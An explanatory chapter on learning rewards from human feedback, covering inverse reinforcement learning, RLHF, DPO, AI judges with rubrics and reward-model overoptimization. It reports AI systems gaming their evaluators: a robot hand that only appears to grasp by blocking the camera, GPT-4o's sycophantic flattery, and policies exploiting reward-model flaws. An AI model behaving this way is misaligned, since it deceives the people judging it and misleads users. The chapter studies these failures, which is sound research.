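An older way to avoid writing a reward is to infer it from good behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) looked for ways to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later suggested this approach for tasks like driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade one aim against another. Their algorithm observes an expert and assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

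The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose you watch an agent in the seven-cell corridor walk from cell 0 to the right exit, and you know that γ = 0.9. Here are three rewards that fit what you saw, and what each implies if someone moves the right exit to ten steps away:

| Left exit | Right exit | Best choice in the original corridor | Best choice in the longer corridor |
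|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | right | left |
| 1 | 10 | right | right |
| 0 | 0 | either | either |

The last row fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns a reward. Researchers need a second criterion to choose among the rewards. Maximum-margin methods favour rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. The university lecture *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists these methods with Ng and Russell's paper as an example. They rule out a reward of zero everywhere, but the reward with the widest margin isn't necessarily the one the expert had.

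Inverse reinforcement learning also needs someone who can demonstrate the task. Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) pointed out that some robots have too many moving parts for a person to control, and that flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Judging the result is easier. Their method, TAMER, lets a person train an agent much as Skinner shaped his pigeon, by watching it and pressing one key for approval or another for disapproval.

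A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's key presses and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future approval, so in effect its discount factor is 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that a good trainer has already thought about the long-term effects of an action before approving of it. Credit assignment is then much easier, since the agent only has to match each key press to an action it took a moment ago. The agent doesn't learn from periods without key presses, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

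Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best methods without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

### Comparing clips

Agents with large neural networks can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will sit and watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking for judgements on less than 1% of what the agent did. Three processes ran at the same time:

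1. The agent acted in its environment and used ordinary reinforcement learning to get more reward from a learned reward model.
2. The system cut pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person picked the better clip, called it a tie or said that the two couldn't be compared.
3. The reward model trained on all the choices so far, leaving out the pairs that people couldn't compare.

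The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that learning from human preferences, like inverse reinforcement learning, aims to recover a hidden human reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers that reward from demonstrations instead.

The reward model averaged the scores of three networks. The system mostly showed people pairs on which the networks disagreed, but on some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

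With 700 human judgements per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues also tried simulated judges that always preferred the clip with more of the true reward. With 1,400 of those judgements, agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly, probably because the learned model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a reward, much as a secondary reinforcer does.

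On seven Atari games, training with 5,500 human judgements gave mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score. That algorithm seldom passed another car by chance, while the human judges gave credit for any progress towards passing one. The human results come from a single training run per task, and one of the researchers was the judge for two of the robot tasks, so small differences are weak evidence.

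The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), training the flip took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which multiplied a measure of backward rotation by a factor that depended partly on the robot's height. The robot learned to flip with this reward too, but OpenAI thought the flip looked much less elegant than the one trained from human judgements.

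Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent answers when they compared clips than when they scored them. The timing of the judgements also mattered. In one test, when the researchers collected them all at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so they contained little evidence about good play. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged.

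### From robots to chatbots

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use reinforcement learning, developers treat the model as the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward arrives when the answer is finished, usually without discounting.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this approach for summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to almost anything a customer might ask. They started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned to predict text from the internet, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the demonstrations and judgements, and the training went like this:

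1. *Demonstrations.* The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by supervised learning. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. *Comparisons.* For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.
3. *Reward model.* The researchers took a model from the first step and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that gives a single number. They trained it to give higher scores to the answers that people ranked higher.
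4. *Policy training.* The model from the first step answered about 31,000 more prompts, for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model can be much smaller than the model it trains. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) even for the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller reward model needed less computation, and training a larger one was sometimes unstable.

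They also found that the pairs from one ranking are too similar to count as separate evidence. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt at once.

### Turning choices into scores

Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer should get, only which answer won. To learn from that, it needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians introduced in 1952. Each answer gets a weight of exp(score), and its chance of winning is its share of the total weight. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, then

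P(first answer wins) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives

P(first answer wins) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))]

So only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how likely each player is to win. A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points. For the robot clips, each score was the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip.

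Suppose that the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the first answer should win with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The *loss*, which training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

- If the person picks the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.
- If the person picks the second, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313.

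Training then moves the two scores further apart if the person chose the first answer, or closer together if they chose the second. The change is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gave to that choice. This difference is 0.269 for the first answer and 0.731 for the second. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an unexpected result causes a larger change than an expected one.

People disagree, so the scores settle where the pushes balance. If 73.1% of people prefer the first answer, the average loss depends on the difference in scores like this:

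| Difference in scores | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.582 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.855 |

A difference of 1 is best because it predicts the actual split. A larger difference makes the model too confident, so its loss is high whenever someone prefers the second answer. People also make mistakes when the better option is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. With a difference of 10, a choice of the lower-scoring answer then has a loss of about 3 instead of 10, so one careless click distorts the learned reward less.

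Adding 5 to the score of every answer doesn't change the differences between scores, so researchers can choose the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average. The difference between two answers' scores depends on how reliably people prefer one to the other, not on how much the choice matters. If 99% of people prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, its score will be 4.6 higher, but if 73% prefer the answer with the safer medical advice, its score will be only 1 higher.

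### Staying close to the starting model

If the policy trained on these scores alone, it could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score of each answer:

reward = score − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, π is the current policy, and β (beta) is the *penalty weight*. If an answer's probability has risen from 50% to 73%, the penalty is β × ln(0.73/0.5), or about 0.38β. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus. The average penalty over the policy's own answers is β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

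Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Neither reason establishes how well the penalty prevents the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

There is a formula for the best policy under this reward. At the optimum, the score minus the penalty must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than another, the policy could gain by moving a little probability to the better one. So for some constant c,

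score − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) = c

Solving for π gives

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(score/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score.

Take the answers with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 again, and suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give either:

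| Penalty weight β | Ratio of the two probabilities | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e¹ ≈ 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

With a weight of 1, the policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. With a weight of 0.1, it almost never gives an answer that 27% of people prefer. Weights used in practice can be even lower. *REBEL* (2024), which compared several training methods on the summarisation task, used 0.05.

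The starting model still matters at these settings. If its odds of giving the better answer were one to a million, a weight of 0.1 would raise the chance to only about 2%. An answer the starting model could never give stays impossible, whatever its score. PPO only approximates the best policy, so a trained model won't match these figures exactly.

### Leaving out the reward model

The same formula led to a method that needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO, turns the formula around to give the score in terms of the policy:

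score = β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + β × ln Z

Any policy can therefore be read as a set of scores, namely those for which it would be the best policy. This is why the paper's subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a reward model". Z would be very hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels:

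difference in scores = β × [ ln(π(first) / π₀(first)) − ln(π(second) / π₀(second)) ]

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β = 1 and the policy moves from 50:50 to 73:27 in favour of the first answer. The difference becomes 0.38 + 0.62 = 1, and if a person prefers the first answer, the loss is 0.313, the same as with the reward model.

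This is supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training, and developers don't have to run a reward model or a value function alongside it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly harm the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the method makes training simpler and more stable.

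A separate reward model can score answers that no person has compared. InstructGPT's last training step depended on this, since none of the 31,000 prompts it used had human labels. Basic DPO learns only from the answers in its data. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so the loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the other answer's probability drops by a larger factor.

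*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the method did as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning. The paper left open how well the method handles unfamiliar prompts compared with a separate reward model. A few experiments can't settle which method is better in general. Nathan Lambert warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that published results in this area are often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings.

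### Summaries and InstructGPT

Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts, whose writers had often added a one- or two-sentence summary. They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred this model's summaries to the original writers' 61% of the time. A model about five times bigger, trained the same way, did better still. Another model was ten times bigger than the first but trained only to imitate human summaries, and its summaries beat the writers' only 43% of the time.

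Length accounts for part of this. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time. The comparisons alone took thousands of hours of work, and the researchers couldn't afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations. The study therefore doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations.

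The gains from InstructGPT were larger. The contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times bigger. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias, and it still answered questions based on false premises as if the premises were true.

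Some of the improvement came from the demonstrations, but InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter model that had only imitated them, with a win rate of 73%. Ouyang and colleagues also compared it with versions of GPT-3 trained on large public collections of language tasks, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT nearly 80% of the time. Those collections favour tasks with answers that a computer can easily mark. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%.

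The contractors who judged the final models had also supplied the training data, which could have made the results look too good. A second group, who had supplied none, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group 70% of the time, compared with 72% for people inside it. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

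Ouyang and colleagues say that they trained their model on the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not on human values in general. They told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The reward model had therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the result.

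### When an AI model does the judging

Human judgements are slow to collect, and developers need new ones whenever they change their minds about what they want. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human judgements about harm with judgements by a language model. People wrote a short list of principles, and the model used them to judge which answers were less harmful. Developers could change the standard by editing the principles instead of collecting new human judgements, and anyone could read the principles to learn the standard.

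More recent methods often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. For a medical question, a rubric might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct points for naming the wrong dose. An AI model marks the answer against each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. By August 2026 there was enough of this work to be reviewed in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). These systems only loosely fit the definition of a learned reward model as a network trained on human judgements, because people may write or check the criteria without ever comparing two answers.

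The judge may need training too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that medium-sized models often struggle to follow a complicated rubric. The paper therefore had several leading AI models mark the same answers and took the median mark for each criterion. It then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to reproduce those marks in the right format. That model then served as the reward model for another policy. The paper calls the rewards used to train the smaller model "verifiable" because a program can check whether the marks match. For criteria that require judgement, however, a match shows only that the smaller model agrees with the larger ones.

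AI models can write the rubrics too. *Rubricon* (October 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of health questions. It used AI-written rubrics to train a model with 9 billion parameters on 1,204 prompts, and tested the model on 500 others using rubrics written by human experts. The model scored higher at every stage of training than a copy trained on rubrics from the strongest earlier method. But the same AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, marked the answers in both training and testing. If Gemini is too generous to a certain style of answer, the trained model could have learned that style and gained from it again in the test, even with the experts' rubrics.

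## Does a learned reward solve the specification problem?

A learned reward model spares developers from writing down what makes an answer good, but three gaps remain between what people want and what the policy learns to do. Take a chatbot that answers questions about health:

- *People may approve of something they don't want.* A worried user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that calls a lump harmless, although what the user wants is to stay healthy.
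- *The reward model may mispredict what people approve of.* Detailed answers won most of the comparisons it learned from, so it gives a high score to a padded answer that people would dislike.
- *The policy may write answers unlike those in the comparisons.* If nobody ever judged a ten-page answer, the reward model's score for one is little more than a guess.

Closing one gap doesn't close the others. A reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still reward the false reassurance about the lump.

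### When people approve of the wrong thing

OpenAI reports that in the 2017 experiments with video clips, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing the clips approved, and training made the behaviour more common. The researchers could fix this only because they had noticed it. They added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the people comparing the clips to estimate depth.

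Chatbots can earn approval by agreeing with people, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for it in a set of human comparisons that developers had used to train reward models. They had a language model label how the two answers in each pair differed, then tested which differences predicted people's choices. Whether an answer matched the user's own views was among the best predictors. In another experiment, both people and a reward model sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

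In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because of this problem. The update, whose release was completed on Friday 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

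OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

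The tests before the release had the same weakness as the reward. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its written guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy, so the company knew what it wanted, but users, at least in the short term, approved of something else.

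### How accurate are reward models?

Even if people approved only of what they wanted, a reward model would still have to predict their choices. It can do this fairly well by relying on features that merely correlate with good answers, such as length and an overly agreeable tone, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) name in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*.

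Length is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, so guessing would succeed half the time. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as the name suggests, favours longer answers, chose correctly 46% of the time overall and only 31% on programming problems. Some real reward models were also bad at judging programs. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, chose the correct program 44% of the time.

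People's preferences are also hard to predict because people disagree. Frick and colleagues also collected 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. The best reward model they tested predicted 67% of the votes, excluding ties. Some errors are unavoidable, because if 70% of people prefer one answer, a model that sees only the answers can predict at most 70% of the votes on that pair.

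Disagreement also affects the trained policy, because when the penalty weight is low, the best policy almost never gives the answer that a minority prefers.

Expert raters disagree too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate chatbot answers, even with a shared rubric. More data can help measure this disagreement more precisely, but it can't settle whose judgement the policy should follow.

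A benchmark can avoid this problem by using questions where one answer is clearly better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not used in other tests. The reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench, the most widely used test of this kind.

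The best model in their table averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers, but only 66.3% at checking whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

One part of the test checks for preferences that a reward model shouldn't have. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should give them similar scores, with a smaller gap between right answers than between right and wrong ones. Otherwise, training would teach the policy to prefer red over green more strongly than it teaches the policy to prefer right answers over wrong ones.

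### Does a better score mean a better policy?

Developers use these benchmarks because training a chatbot with each reward model would cost too much. Whether a benchmark is useful depends on how they plan to use the reward model.

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per question. The correlation between a reward model's score on their benchmark and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

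The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted bad results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy being trained.

How well a reward model suited the policy mattered a great deal. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because developers had built them from a different version of the language model than the policy. Results were also much worse when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

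Frick and colleagues ran a more direct test with human voters. They had nine popular reward models each choose between answers from the same chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used DPO to train a copy of the chatbot on each model's choices, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. The best copy had a rating of 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the original, although the differences were too small to be sure that training had made them worse.

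Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce chatbots that voters rated lower. This counts less against RewardBench than it might seem to, because the researchers had deliberately picked models that scored well on it, and a test may separate good models from bad ones without ranking the good ones correctly. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which did very badly at judging programs, produced the third-best chatbot.

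Frick and colleagues report that their own measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the voters' ratings. However, they compared many measures on only nine chatbots, so the best measures' results may be partly due to luck. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker areas tended to predict the result better than its average score did. They suggest this is because training can exploit a weakness in any area.

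### Too much of a good score

A policy changes during training, so it can start writing answers that the reward model has not learned to score. Measuring the effect requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human judgements would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

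This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. At first both scores rose, but later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

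Gao and colleagues found formulas for these curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The gold score, counted from 0 at the start, is then roughly

- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α measures how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how strongly the errors of the reward model pull the score back down. (This β is not the weight of the drift penalty.) For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it goes like this:

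| d | Number of answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, picking the best of 22,000 answers is no better than picking the best of six. Halving β would make the peak twice as high and twice as far out. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse.

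Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus some noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Picking high-scoring answers then selects equally for quality and luck. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is only 1 point better than the mean on average, but higher-scoring answers still tend to be better.

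The quality falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy leaves the range of answers the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

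The drift penalty didn't solve this. In their experiments, it worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

### What later experiments added

The experiment is four years old and used a reward model rather than a person as its ground truth. But Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, note that other researchers found the same rise and fall in 2024 with methods such as DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent it.

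Baldo and colleagues used reward models trained on real human preferences to train a model with 35 billion parameters to counsel patients and to write short stories. They measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell.

They could also see what the policy had learned. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start, and almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, so a judge comparing two replies would have no reason to object to it. The repetition is noticeable only when someone reads many replies together, which pairwise comparisons don't allow.

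Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help, but had no neat formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of N answers beats the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations, a margin that grows very slowly with N. The limit K has a similar effect, because a policy that stays close to the starting model can't be very selective.

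To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter model supply between 600 and 300,000 comparisons in place of people. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, or about 95% to 96% when they added realistic noise to the labels. A straight line accounted for 57% at most. With the smallest reward models, though, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

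The slow growth makes it harder to fix the reward model by adding data. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical substitute for reinforcement learning, with no human judges. The researchers also located each peak using the gold score, which a real developer can't see.

### Can developers repair the reward model?

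One approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they disagree about. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of doing this are versions of one formula:

cautious score = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

Here β sets the degree of caution. When β is very large, the formula gives the average of the scores, and when β is close to 0, it gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the average minus a penalty for disagreement equal to the variance of the scores divided by 2β.

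Suppose that four reward models give an answer a score of 2 and a fifth gives it −2, while all five give another answer a score of 1:

| β | Disputed answer, full formula | Disputed answer, variance penalty | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.40 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −14.8 | 1 |

The disputed answer still wins with β = 10 but loses with β = 1. At β = 0.1 the variance penalty becomes absurd, because it puts the answer far below the lowest score any model gave it. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the drift penalty as β by default, though they say the two don't have to match. Developers often set that weight near 0.05, so the default could be extremely cautious.

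The paper contains no new experiments. It reports earlier findings that such ensembles reduce reward hacking, but also that the models in an ensemble can share the same faults. If all five reward models score padded answers too highly, they will agree, and no formula based on disagreement will lower the score.

Lu and colleagues tried to make the reward model's scores depend more on the prompt. They trained a program to reconstruct a list of numbers representing the prompt from the answer alone. This should be easy when the answer addresses what the user asked, and harder when it is mostly flattery or padding, which look much the same whatever the prompt was. They used the size of the error as an extra signal in training the reward model.

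As intended, the program chose a good answer over a rewrite with the same content in a different style 87.7% of the time. But it was no better than chance at identifying which of two answers people had preferred, so the signal can only supplement human judgements. The signal can also penalise a proper refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb, because it looks off-topic. The researchers had to switch the signal off in such cases.

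With this addition, a reward model's accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. This is weak evidence that it would train a better chatbot, given what Frick and colleagues found about that benchmark. Lu and colleagues also report a more relevant result, that in best-of-n sampling their reward model picked shorter answers that won more often after a correction for length.

Baldo and colleagues corrected the reward model's scores during training without changing the model itself. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and may write a new penalty. A second language model checks every answer against the current penalties, and each one that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. The system drops a penalty once the habit it targets has disappeared.

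| | Reward model's score near the end | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The policies trained with penalties had lower scores from the reward model but did better on the benchmarks. Much of the gap near the end of training arose because the other policies got worse, which a developer could have avoided by stopping at the right time. Compared with ordinary training at its best point, the policies with penalties were still ahead by 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in writing. The counselling data and reward model are proprietary to the company that did the research, so outsiders can't easily check that half of the result. The method also relies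 on a language model to identify bad habits, so it would miss any that the language model also rates highly.

The most obvious repair is to ask people for new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers train a new reward model k times along the way. Each stage then covers a distance of only d/k, and adding up the stages gives

d × (α − β log d + β log k)

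The gain from using k reward models instead of one is β × d × log k, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from two to four. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes α and β stay the same at every stage. It also applies only to errors that come from unfamiliar answers. If the people comparing answers like flattery, their new comparisons will favour it too.

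Baldo and colleagues tested something similar by retraining their reward model on the bad habits their method had discovered, then training a policy on it. The policy still learned to exploit the retrained model, and adding penalties still gave better results. The experiment suggests that removing the known faults leaves others to find, although one round of retraining is not the same as a steady supply of human judgements.

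### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think better reward models can't solve the problem. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues separate problems that better RLHF could fix from those they think need a different approach. They count the poor generalisation of reward models as fixable. The problems they call fundamental include that people can't judge difficult work well, that a policy can learn to mislead them, and that a single reward function can't represent a society whose members disagree. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on RLHF alone, but not that they should abandon it.

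Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are the wrong target even if a model could predict them perfectly. A preference for one answer over another leaves out the reasons for it, and people's values may not fit on a single scale, as in the cases that violate completeness. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected by it could agree on. We judge doctors, for example, by standards of good medical practice and not only by whether patients liked the appointment. Some of those standards require telling patients things they would rather not hear.

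This explains the GPT-4o failure well. OpenAI had a written standard against sycophancy, and its users' approval pulled the model away from it. But a standard like "don't be sycophantic" still has to be turned into a reward before it can be used in training. Someone must decide whether a particular answer is kind or merely flattering, and developers would probably ask people or AI models to do this by comparing or scoring answers. The proposal usefully changes what these judges are asked, but the reward model can still mispredict their judgments, and the policy can still exploit those errors.

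The best defence of RLHF is that it only has to be better than the alternatives. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, and OpenAI reports that people could also use it to teach a goal the game didn't score, driving exactly level with the other cars. For counselling or stories, nobody has a good written reward to compare it with. Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought of, while a preference model can pick up qualities that are hard to put into words.

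That defence gives a convincing reason to use learned rewards, but it doesn't show how far developers can trust them. A reward model can be far better than any written rule for choosing among six answers and still do harm when it chooses among 22,000. The results with evolving penalties also suggest that developers can use both written rules and learned rewards, since the policies did best when written rules corrected the learned reward.

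## What happens when the reward is an automatic check?

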